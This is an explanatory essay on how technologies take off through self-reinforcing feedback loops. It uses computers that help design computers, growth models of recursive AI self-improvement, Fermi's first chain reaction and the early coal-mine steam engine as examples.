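# How a technology takes off when it is used to improve itself, with computers that design computers as the example

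## What it means for a technology to improve itself

Some technologies exist for decades or centuries with little effect, then improve fast and spread widely. Mechanical calculation went through such a slow period. Pascal and Leibniz designed simple calculating machines in the seventeenth century, and the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a much more complicated one in the nineteenth, which he never completed. Computing machinery began to improve rapidly only with the electronic computers of the 1940s. In a passing remark in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, blamed the British Treasury for Babbage's failure. Lack of money may well explain that failure, but it does not settle why some technologies take so long to improve, because a government or an investor needs some reason to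 think that a machine will repay its cost.

A dormant technology works in some form, but people do little to use or improve it for a long time. One explanation of how dormancy ends is that people find a self-reinforcing use for the technology, one that helps to design, make or pay for more or better versions of it. Better versions then serve that use better, which leads to still better versions. This is a positive feedback loop, in which more of something leads to still more of it.

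The explanation combines a general claim, that a technology takes off when a self-reinforcing use for it appears, with the particular claim that computers are such a case because engineers use them to design new computers. Either claim could be true without the other. Engineers might gain so little from designing computers with computers that the loop explains almost nothing about computers' progress, and other technologies might have taken off through such loops even if computers did not.

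A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and other components. Designing a chip means deciding what the circuit should do, which components it needs and where each one goes. Software that does or checks steps of this work is called design automation. In fabrication, a factory uses light to print the circuit's pattern onto silicon discs, called wafers, and builds up the components layer by layer.

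Most discussions measure progress in chips by Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, proposed a faster version in 1965, with the number doubling every year to reach 65,000 components per chip by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. According to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*, Moore attributed the progress up to then to advances in photolithography (printing with light), wafer size, process technology and "circuit and device cleverness". Only the last is clearly a matter of design. Moore didn't say how much each factor contributed, and computers can help with fabrication too, but his list is a reason not to credit all of Moore's law to better design tools.

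Moore's law also calls for caution because the forecast became a self-fulfilling prophecy and one of the industry's driving principles, according to the Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History*. If firms planned their products to a two-year schedule, part of the law's regularity comes from that schedule. Mollick (2006) also found that the law's actual performance did not match the glowing descriptions of it as a stable measure.

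### Three routes

A technology can improve itself by helping to design its successor. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computer workstations, which worked out many details of the next generation's design. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives this example in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* and adds that computers also help to manufacture computers, by controlling the automated factories that make them with human guidance but little direct intervention. Steam engines similarly helped to mine the coal that other steam engines burned.

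The last way a technology can improve itself is through sales that pay for its further development. The computer scientist Gregory Rawlins gives the example of batteries and flat screens in *Machines That Own the World*, a chapter of his book *Moths to the Flame*. Once these were good enough, portable computers became economic to make. Sales of portables then paid for better batteries and screens, which manufacturers also put into video cameras and television sets. Sales of those products enlarged the market again and led the industry to develop still better batteries and screens, which made portables better too.

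The money route does not require the technology to do anything to itself, so it exists for any product with growing sales and some room for improvement, including television sets. It therefore cannot explain why computers in particular improved so fast, unless they sold unusually well or research on them paid unusually well. Rawlins also pointed out that it lasts only while the market grows and the technology still improves. The design route is more specific to computers, and it is what people usually mean when they call computers self-improving.

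The design route has its own weakness, because it speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a new chip takes twelve months to design and then twelve more to bring into production. Software that makes design ten times faster cuts the total from 24 months to a little over 13, and no further improvement in the software can bring it below 12. Production is then the bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process because the technology does not speed it up.

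### A single gain and a repeated one

Using a technology to improve itself does not always produce lasting growth. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys a ten-year bond for $10,000, which pays $500 a year, and he spends the $500 as well. He believes he has discovered compound interest because he has used his earnings to raise his earnings. But his total earnings after *t* years have only gone from 100,000 × *t* to 100,500 × *t*, which is still linear growth.

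Now let him start with $100,000 in bonds at 5 percent interest and put 80 percent of the interest into more bonds each year. His holdings *y* then grow according to

d*y*/d*t* = 0.8 × 0.05 × *y* = 0.04*y*,

and the solution is *y* = $100,000 × e^(0.04*t*). They double about every 17 years for as long as he keeps reinvesting. This is exponential growth, growth at a constant percentage rate, so that each doubling takes the same time.

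In a case between these two, the loop is real but hardly matters. If the friend invests 0.1 percent of everything he earns, including the interest, he does earn interest on his interest. But after ten years he owns roughly $1,000 of bonds, which pay him about $50 a year on top of a $100,000 salary, so the loop explains almost none of his income.

Yudkowsky's test for telling such cases apart is whether the friend would earn more later if $10,000 dropped on him from the sky. Loop strength measures this kind of effect. It is the percentage by which the rate of improvement, meaning the amount gained per year, rises when the technology itself improves by one percent and other inputs stay fixed. The single bond has a strength of zero, because further earnings add nothing to later income. The reinvested bonds have a strength of exactly one, because one percent more bonds yields one percent more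 new bonds each year. With a strength between zero and one, the loop helps, but percentage growth slows down unless people keep adding effort from outside. Above one, percentage growth speeds up as the technology improves, even with no increase in outside inputs, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

Diminishing returns usually weaken self-improvement, because each further improvement tends to take more effort than the last. Economists look for them in research productivity, the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. If research productivity falls while progress stays steady, research effort must be growing.

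Yudkowsky applied his test to chips by imagining that Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or that they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they gained the speed but none of the knowledge. He guessed that a doubling that normally took eighteen months would take perhaps nineteen with the older computers and seventeen with the newer ones. At eighteen months per doubling, computing power grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so his guess implies that a hundredfold better tool changes the pace of progress by about 6 percent. The loop strength for the tools alone would then be close to zero. If he was right, something other than engineers having better computers drove most of Moore's law.

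Yudkowsky said that he did not work at Intel and could not answer the question. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that engineers must simulate a modern chip before they make it, and that the machines of 1998 could not do this for a chip with a billion transistors. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would connect many old machines and pay somewhat more, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real difficulty. Neither of them had measurements. But as the objection suggests, Yudkowsky's guess may overlook that a tool that is merely convenient for designing simpler chips can be indispensable for more complex ones.

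For contrast, Yudkowsky described a strong loop, in which the researchers are themselves software running on the chips they design, so faster chips make them think faster. The first doubling of chip speed takes eighteen months. The next takes nine, because the researchers now do eighteen months of thinking in half the time. The one after that takes four and a half, and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to three years. Physical limits would stop any such process, and Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic, but it shows how much stronger the loop would be if engineers ran on the computers they design instead of only working with them.

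The economist Robin Hanson, also replying under the essay, observed that growth factors can reinforce one another in a loop without growth accelerating. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, since feeding a process back into itself gives slower growth than before if the returns are poor enough. Although they disagreed about much else, both held that finding a loop is not enough to predict the shape of the growth curve.

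### Where the idea comes from

Writers on machines that design better machines usually cite *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), but Good had already written in 1959 that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he supposed that engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen by 1978.

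Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. That last step is the weak point. The definition implies that the machine can design a better successor than people can, but not that the successor's successor will be as easy to reach. If each step is much harder than the one before, the process slows down. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats it as an open question whether machines that reinvest their gains in intelligence would get sustained returns. He also warns against confusing Good's thesis with a general speedup of the economy, which could happen without any machine smarter than a person.

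Good's argument is thus about machines that replace the human designer, which do much more than a computer that checks an engineer's circuit. For the period before such machines exist, he thought it uneconomical to build a machine with only ordinary human abilities, since there are cheaper ways to produce human brains, and a machine at perhaps double the cost might be ultraintelligent. That would be one reason for dormancy, because a machine just short of the useful level is worth little. He also expected that by about 1980 people and machines working closely together would achieve enough to attract large grants for further development, which is an early form of the money route.

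Popular writers later extended the idea from future machines to existing ones. Rawlins wrote that computers' self-improvement might well continue for a long time because computers help people design and build better ones, but he did not estimate how much they help. Kurzweil turned the idea into a general law that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, supplies more capable methods for creating the next. In his account, any one method, such as shrinking transistors on a flat chip, follows an S-curve of slow growth, fast growth and levelling off, and a new method takes over when the old one is exhausted. By his figures, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years around 1950 and about every year when he was writing.

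If those figures are right, growth did accelerate. But Kurzweil attributes the shortening to people putting more resources into computing as it became more cost-effective. An acceleration that depends on drawing ever more people and capital from the rest of the economy is not self-sustaining, and it must slow when there are no more to draw. Kurzweil also infers that progress is exponential from the observation that each generation of tools helps to make the next. The bond example shows why that inference needs a further premise about how much the tools help.

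*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) distinguishes cascades from cycles. In a cascade, one thing leads to a different thing, as farming led to trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. In a cycle, the output goes back in as input, and the same transformation happens again. Economists can measure a cycle because it repeats. Discoveries are harder to measure because each happens only once and there is no common unit for counting them. Repeating Newton's work, for example, would not produce a calculus twice as powerful. Chip progress falls between cycles and discoveries. It can be measured by the number of components, but engineers cannot apply the same improvement twice, and each doubling needs new inventions.

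The smooth curve of Moore's law is poor evidence about what caused it. Yudkowsky noted that the data fit equally well whether progress depends on calendar time or on the time researchers spend thinking, because human researchers have always thought at about the same speed. Growth models can show how strong a feedback loop must be before growth accelerates, but not how strong any actual loop is. A historical case can show that a loop existed before a take-off, but not that it caused the take-off. The record of computer design shows which tasks software took over. Economic measurement can estimate the gain in speed, though it has trouble separating that gain from the effect of hiring more researchers. Experiments with AI chip design can isolate a tool's effect on one task, but not on the whole development of a chip. AI developers' own figures cover more of the process, but the developers have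 a stake in the answer.

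## What growth models say about slow starts and sudden take-offs

On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. They had stacked graphite and uranium into a pile of 57 layers. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and others split more uranium atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of neutrons from one split atom that split another. According to Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Fermi had calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57.

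Strips covered with cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, held *k* down while the team worked. Any one strip was enough to keep the pile below the threshold, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project. Fermi had the last strip pulled out a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. he had the strip pulled out another twelve inches, and this time the count kept rising, doubling every two minutes with *k* at 1.0006.

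The reaction levelled off when *k* was below 1 because a few uranium atoms split without being hit, so the pile always had a small supply of new neutrons, but each of these started a chain that eventually died out. The chain contains on average 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and about 1,700 when it is 0.9994. The positive feedback loop therefore existed well before the take-off, and close to the threshold it multiplied the outside supply more than a thousandfold, but the reaction would have stopped without that supply. Above 1, the reaction could grow without it because each generation of neutrons produced a slightly larger one. At 1.0006, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a doubling every two minutes means that a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average.

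Accounts differ on how long the reaction ran. Yudkowsky says Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, enough for fourteen doublings, or about 16,000-fold growth. The American Physical Society also gives 28 minutes. But *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (Physics Today, 2015) gives only 4.5 minutes, and Argonne National Laboratory treats the 28 minutes as the time it took to reach a self-sustaining reaction. These differences affect the estimate of total growth but not the threshold.

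Yudkowsky called the analogy with self-improving machines inexact. A reader of his essay objected that Fermi had a precise mechanism and tested its predictions, while Yudkowsky had not yet produced a quantitative model of his. The objection is fair, because for most technologies nobody can calculate in advance where such a threshold lies.

### Two different thresholds

Let *A* measure how good a technology is, and suppose that its rate of improvement equals *A* raised to the power of the loop strength *s*:

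d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*s*.

If *A* starts at 1, the solution is *A* = (1 + *t*/2)² for a strength of 0.5, *A* = e^*t* for a strength of 1, and *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)² for a strength of 1.5. These formulas give the following values.

| Time *t* | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
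| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |

With a strength of 1.5, *A* goes to infinity at *t* = 2. The percentage growth rate is d*A*/d*t* divided by *A*, or *A*^(*s* − 1), so it falls as the technology improves if *s* is below 1 and rises if *s* is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − *s*) times as long as the one before, a factor of 1.41 at a strength of 0.5, 1 at a strength of 1 and 0.71 at a strength of 1.5. The curves are hard to tell apart early on. At *t* = 0.5, the highest is less than 15 percent above the lowest.

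Both *k* and the loop strength have a threshold at 1, but the two thresholds mark different things. When *k* stays slightly above 1, the number of neutrons grows by the same percentage in every generation, so the growth is exponential and the loop strength is exactly 1. Fermi's pile would have grown faster than exponentially only if *k* had risen as the neutrons multiplied. When *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out after the outside supply of neutrons stops, whereas a technology with a loop strength of 0.5 keeps improving, though by a smaller percentage each year.

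Growth with a strength below 1 can still be fast. At a strength of 0.9, the solution is (1 + *t*/10)^10, which reaches about 1,000 at *t* = 10. An exponential reaches about 22,000 by then, but someone who watched only the first few doublings could easily mistake one for the other.

World population is probably the best-known case of growth that was faster than exponential for a long time. According to rough figures in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0 to 400 million, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The paper explains that more people meant more farmers and more people to think of better ways to farm, so doubling the population more than doubled the output. But returns eventually fall as any such process approaches physical limits, so accelerating growth is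 only one part of an S-curve.

### Loops with several steps

A loop usually passes through several steps, and a change in any of them changes its strength. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its steps, then add the strengths of separate loops to get the total. A step's elasticity is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by one percent.

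Suppose, with invented numbers, that one percent faster computers make design software 0.5 percent more effective, and that one percent more effective software raises the rate at which engineers improve computers by 0.4 percent. This loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If faster computers also bring in more revenue, and the research funded by that revenue adds 0.3, the total is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues also count the direct effect of past progress on further progress, which is negative if the easy improvements have already been made. An effect of −0.4 would reduce the total to 0.1.

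Long loops tend to be weak because the elasticities of their steps multiply. Three steps with an elasticity of 0.5 each give a strength of only 0.125, and a single step with an elasticity of zero breaks the loop. But several loops can pass the threshold together even when none does alone. Forethought adds up loops this way too, but warns that their strengths are correlated. If two loops share a weak step, both are weak, so extra loops are weaker evidence than they seem that the total passes the threshold.

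When only one thing accumulates, such as design knowledge, it is enough to add up the strengths of the feedback loops. If factories or data accumulate as well, Cunningham and colleagues use a matrix that records how strongly each quantity speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole system amplifies a change, is greater than 1. By their rough calibration, the loops in AI development are not yet strong enough for growth to keep accelerating on its own.

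All this treats elasticities as constant, and a bottleneck makes them fall. Take again the chip that needs a year of design and then a year to bring into production. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the speeds of these two halves, the speed *A* of the whole project satisfies

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

If design takes half of a project's time, software that makes design ten times as fast makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast, and software that makes design a hundred times as fast makes the project 1.98 times as fast. Further gains in design can't make the project more than twice as fast, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before.

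The effect on the loop is worse than the effect on the total. At the start, making design one percent faster makes the project 0.5 percent faster. After the tenfold gain, the same improvement makes the project only 0.09 percent faster, and after the hundredfold gain, 0.01 percent. Any loop that passes through this step weakens by the same proportion. A loop can therefore stay above the threshold for a while and then fall below it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The same thing happens when a process is already near its ceiling, since a process that is 50 percent efficient can double its efficiency only once. The spurt can continue if the technology also begins to speed up the other half of the project. So predicting how far a loop will go requires knowing which tasks remain, as well as how well the software does its current ones.

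### Difficulty and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when the benefit of a better technology outweighs the growing difficulty of improving it further. In his model, the gain is how much a small improvement raises the percentage growth that a given research effort achieves. Hardening is how much the same improvement lowers that growth by making the next one harder. The reproduction number *R* is the gain divided by the hardening.

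For example, suppose a one percent improvement could raise later growth by 0.6 percent, but only half of this survives testing and reaches the next version, so the realised gain is 0.3. Then *R* is 1.5 if hardening is 0.2, and 0.75 if hardening is 0.4. *R* has the same threshold as the loop strength, although its name suggests Fermi's *k*. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, and if the feedback is immediate, a gain *g* and a hardening *σ* give a loop strength of 1 + *g* − *σ*, which is 1.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

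In the basic version of the model, more researchers or more money speed up progress without changing *R*. The speed of growth is therefore poor evidence of whether *R* is above or below 1. Burtsev also shows that crossing this threshold may go unnoticed at first. When *R* is only just above 1, the effect of an extra improvement appears so gradually that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

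*R* need not stay above 1. In Burtsev's scenarios, hardening grows without limit as AI approaches the ceiling of what its current methods allow. In one scenario, *R* starts at 0.75, rises as more of the gain gets through to the next version, and passes 1 about 11 percent of the way to the ceiling. It peaks near 1.06 and falls back below 1 at about 30 percent. Although this episode is brief and weak, feedback gets AI halfway to the ceiling in 13 years instead of 24. In another scenario, *R* never reaches 1, but feedback still gets AI four-fifths of the way in 74 years instead of 96. A new method could raise the ceiling and begin another episode. Nobody has measured the gain or the hardening, so Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration. The scenarios show only that feedback can save decades even when *R* stays below 1.

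The length of each improvement cycle also matters. If a developer gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, its lead grows when *R* is above 1. When research is very fast compared with the delay *τ* between an improvement and its effect on later research, Burtsev finds that the lead grows at a yearly rate of about ln *R*/*τ*, which means it multiplies by *R* once per cycle. With *R* at 1.5 and a two-year cycle, the lead is 1.5 times as large after two years. With the same *R* and a three-month cycle, it goes through eight cycles in that time and becomes 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as large. Adding researchers cannot push growth past this limit unless they also shorten the cycle.

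In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the fastest loops will dominate. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips. Others take months, such as improving how developers train an AI model, or seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model. The very short loops change only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

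### Researchers on their own chips, and the case for weak returns

Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers, who are themselves software running on the chips they design, are the standard example of a loop far above the threshold. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he derives their progress as follows. Let *y* be the amount of time the researchers have experienced and *v* the speed of their chips. Moore's law says that speed grows exponentially with research time, so in suitable units *v* = e^*y*. But faster chips also make the researchers experience more time per calendar year, so d*y*/d*t* = *v*. Together these give

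d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*.

Dividing by e^*y* and integrating from *y* = 0 at *t* = 0 gives 1 − e^(−*y*) = *t*, and therefore

*y* = −ln(1 − *t*) and *v* = 1/(1 − *t*).

Both go to infinity at *t* = 1, which is about 26 months if the doubling time is eighteen months. If the researchers become faster only after each complete doubling, the same process takes three years. In terms of the equation for *A*, the speed obeys d*v*/d*t* = *v*², so the loop strength is 2.

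Obstacles that only take thought to overcome barely slow such researchers. Yudkowsky supposes that chips designed by humans would have stagnated for ten years after 2020. Researchers whose chips had become 256 times faster by then would get through those ten years of work in about two weeks. But the example assumes that sensors, robots and factories all speed up along with the researchers. Hanson objected that the model was extremely stark and left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Ord adds that Moore's law has needed growing amounts of labour and capital, and that practical limits exist on how quickly a new generation of chips can be made.

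Those limits prevent growth from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose that manufacturing prevents any doubling from taking less than three months. The first three doublings take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and every later one takes three. Speed then grows sixteenfold a year, which is extremely fast but is ordinary exponential growth. Ord proves that any minimum time for going around the loop rules out infinite growth in a finite time, no matter how much each cycle adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If each cycle squared the speed, it would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, but it would still be finite at every date. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A model that goes to infinity must stop fitting before then, though it may fit well for part of the way.

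The computer scientist Ed Felten made an argument at the other extreme in a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. He supposes that a machine's ability to improve machines rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence *I*, so that d*I*/d*t* is proportional to ln *I*. Over a time *T*, intelligence then grows roughly like *T* ln *T*, which he calls "barely more than linear". When *I* goes from a thousand to a million, its logarithm doubles, so a machine a thousand times better improves machines only twice as fast. The loop strength in this case is 1/ln *I*, which falls from about 0.14 at a thousand to 0.07 at a million and keeps falling as *I* grows, but never reaches zero.

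Felten's evidence is computer chess. Over more than thirty years, both the computing power available to chess programs and the efficiency of their algorithms grew exponentially, yet the programs' Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line. He found it very plausible that designing machines has similar returns, although he admitted nobody can know for sure.

Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player rated 100 points higher should win about 64 percent of the time, or odds of 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. We can't tell from the chess record which scale is right for a machine's ability to design machines, so the record supports Felten's assumption less than it seems to. But his more basic point, that the returns determine whether self-improvement leads to an explosion,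 still holds.

Loop strength depends on the scale used to measure the technology. If *A* grows exponentially, its loop strength is 1, but ln *A* grows linearly and has a loop strength of 0. Chips are easier to measure than intelligence because one can count their components. Even so, when someone reports that progress in chips has accelerated, it matters whether they mean the number of components, the speed, or what people can do with the chips.

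### Why growth can stay flat for so long

Growth may stay flat for a long time because the feedback loop is below the threshold at which it can sustain itself. The technology helps to produce more of itself, but people must keep adding money and effort, much as Fermi's pile could not sustain a reaction before the last pull of the control rod. Once some step in the loop improves enough, growth continues without that outside support. The change may be small, and it can happen outside the technology itself. Burtsev shows that several developers can each have an *R* below 1 while the group has an *R* above 1. For example, if two firms each have an *R* of 0.7 and each passes on improvements worth 0.4 to the other, the combined figure is 1.1. Better exchange between firms could therefore start a take-off without any new invention.

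Exponential growth from a tiny base also looks flat for a long time, even though its growth rate never changes. Suppose that sales of a product start at one millionth of their eventual level and double every two years. They need 33 years to reach 10 percent of that level and less than seven more to reach all of it. Most people would notice only the last few doublings and might look for a cause of the take-off when there was none. Some exponential growth is too slow to take off on a human timescale. Felten gives the example of a savings account that pays one percent interest, whose balance takes about 70 years to double.

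Combinatorial models offer a different explanation, in which new technologies are combinations of old ones. The biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the term "adjacent possible" for what could arise next, given what exists now. Nobody could build a space shuttle, for example, before someone had invented rocketry. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman, 2019) starts with a stock of items. Each subset of the stock has a small probability of producing a new item, and the probability is smaller for larger subsets. New items join the stock and make further combinations possible.

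Their worked example starts with ten items. When there are *n* items, new ones appear at an average rate of 1.01^*n* − 1 per unit of time, which is about one every ten units at the start. The number of items is expected to explode after about 242 units, with a standard deviation of 12. By the same formula, it takes about 195 units to reach 100 items and only 47 more to go from 100 to infinity. The percentage growth rate hardly changes for most of this time. It is about 1.0 percent per unit with 10 items and 1.7 percent with 100, but 29 percent with 500.

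*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022; TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible") studies a version that moves in discrete steps. If every combination succeeded, two items would become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. If one in a hundred succeeds at each step, a stock of two items takes 85 steps to explode, while a stock of ten takes 4. If one percent of the items also become obsolete at each step, the stock of two never takes off. A society could stay in the flat period because it has too few technologies to combine or because it loses them too quickly.

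These models resemble Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers. Each new item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the growth rate rises exponentially with the number of items, just as the researchers' speed rises exponentially with the time they have experienced. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) gives the continuous-time solution, which diverges logarithmically, as −ln(1 − *t*) does.

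The combinatorial explanation assumes a steady supply of people to find and test combinations. Cortês and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest a future version in which the number of inventors limits growth. Steel and colleagues support their model with the history of human tools, from perhaps a dozen kinds in the early Stone Age to several hundred by 15,000 years ago, thousands by 5,000 years ago and billions today. These numbers are very rough, and any model with accelerating growth would fit them. The model also describes only how many technologies exist. It does not explain why a particular one took off when it did, unless that technology first needed another specific one to combine with.

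### What data would tell them apart

The easiest check is to plot the record on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line. If the flat period and the apparent take-off lie on the same line, the technology grew at a steady percentage rate from a tiny base. If the line bends upwards, the percentage growth rate rose, and a threshold or an explosion of combinations becomes a more likely explanation.

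Growth could also speed up because governments and firms started to spend more, even if the technology was not helping to improve itself. To check this, one needs the number of researchers and the amount of money spent in the same years. If the growth rate rose only as much as one would expect from these inputs, the feedback loop explains little of the rise. If the threshold explanation is right, growth should speed up only after people begin to use the technology to improve itself, and it should speed up less where they could not use it that way.

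Testing the combinatorial explanation requires different records, which show the earlier technologies each new one draws on. Patents could provide these because they cite earlier patents, and Cortês and colleagues mention a study that applied the model to the family tree of US patents. The growth rate should depend on how many different components were available if combinations drove the take-off, and on how good the technology itself had become if a self-reinforcing use drove it. If combinations were the cause, several technologies that share components should also take off at about the same time.

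Burtsev would measure the loop directly, recording over several successive cycles how much an improvement speeds up later research, how much of that speedup carries over to the next version, how long the cycle takes and how fast the difficulty grows. The best evidence of this kind would come from an experiment. Fermi could put a cadmium strip back and watch the neutron count fall. The equivalent for chips is Yudkowsky's thought experiment about Intel, which takes away the engineers' software to see how much more slowly they work.

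Even good measurements may leave the answer open near the threshold. If a technology improves by 20 percent a year and outside inputs don't change, a loop strength of 0.9 would lower that rate to 16 percent after a tenfold improvement, and a strength of 1.1 would raise it to 25 percent. Ten years of slightly higher or lower research budgets could produce the same difference. Past growth may also give no warning of an explosion. In one variant that Cortês and colleagues study, most new items come from improving a single old one and only a few from combinations. The number of items then grows almost perfectly exponentially for about 200 steps before it explodes. Ord concludes that a loop strength measured over a limited period is some evidence about what will happen later, but can neither establish nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how the strength will change.

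## The steam engine in the coal mine

The steam engine is the best-known historical example of a technology whose use helped it spread. The first engines that sold in any number pumped water out of coal mines and burned coal from the same mines. They let miners reach deeper coal, which could fuel more engines. Coal was also used to make iron, ironworks cast cylinders for engines, and engines later pulled coal trains. These links took more than a century to form, so not all of them can explain why steam power began to grow.

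### From Hero to Watt

In the first century AD, Hero of Alexandria made a metal ball that spun as steam escaped from it. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022) points out in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?* that it had no practical use, because it burned a lot of fuel for little power and someone had to keep refilling it with cold water. It also had almost nothing in common with later engines except that it used steam. A good use alone would not have been enough for steam power to take off, because someone still had to invent a different machine.

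*The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) traces that machine to seventeenth-century research on atmospheric pressure. In 1690 Denis Papin, a former assistant of the physicist Robert Boyle, described a cylinder with a little water under a piston. When he heated the water, steam pushed the piston up. When the cylinder cooled, the steam condensed and left a vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down with enough force to lift a weight. But the device could not repeat the stroke by itself.

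Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. It filled a metal vessel with steam and then cooled the vessel, so that the atmosphere pushed water up from below into the vacuum. Fresh steam then forced the water further up a pipe. In practice each lift reached only about 20 to 30 feet, and metalworkers could not yet make boilers that were safe at higher pressures, so few mines used the pump.

Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, avoided high-pressure steam. His engine had a large rocking beam with a piston hanging from one end and the pump rods from the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder below it. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down, which lifted the rods. Local craftsmen could build most of the engine and make the rods long enough for a deep mine. According to *Raising water by fire*,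 by the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, the first Newcomen engine for which there is firm evidence was built in 1712 at a coal mine near Dudley Castle in Staffordshire.

Each stroke of this engine heated the cylinder and then cooled it, which wasted most of the fuel. James Watt, who made instruments at the University of Glasgow, studied the problem while repairing a small model of the engine. If he kept the cylinder hot, some of the injected water boiled in the vacuum and weakened the stroke, but if he let it cool, he had to use steam to reheat it. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. He patented the idea in 1769 but had no full-size engines at work until 1776. In the 1780s he added mechanisms that let the engine turn a shaft smoothly enough to drive machines in mills.

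### Why a wasteful engine paid

Engineers measured an engine's fuel economy by its duty, the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot with a bushel of coal. The duties below come from Nuvolari, who also gives a rule for converting them to coal burned per horsepower-hour (the work one horsepower does in an hour).

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines near Newcastle, average in 1769 | 5.6 | 30 lb |
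| Newcomen engine improved by John Smeaton, 1772 | 9.5 | 18 lb |
| Watt's early pumping engines | 18 | 9 lb |
| Watt's later pumping engines | 26 | 7 lb |

A bushel of coal weighed 84 pounds in Newcastle and 94 in Cornwall, where many of Watt's engines worked, so the table may slightly exaggerate his lead.

The Newcastle engines turned less than one percent of the coal's heat into useful work. At that rate, an engine that delivered ten horsepower day and night burned more than three tons of coal a day. In most places somebody would have had to buy this coal and haul it in by cart or boat, but at a coal mine the engine stood next to its fuel. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, notes in *The Newcomen steam engine* (The Roots of Progress) that the engine apparently burned small pieces of coal that had little other use.

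The usual alternative was horses. In *The Miner's Friend* (1702), Savery estimated that a pump doing the work of two horses could replace ten or twelve, because a mine had to keep that many to have two working around the clock. Fuel was almost free at a coal mine, so even a very inefficient engine could cost less than the horses.

Coalfields adopted the steam engine much more readily than Cornwall, which mined tin and copper and where the price of coal brought in by sea held the engine back. Devereaux argues that the engine had to start in a coal mine, because an iron or gold mine would have had to ship in the fuel. That is a little too strong, since Cornish mines began to install Newcomen engines in the 1720s, and Nuvolari thinks it very likely that one of them had an engine as early as 1710.

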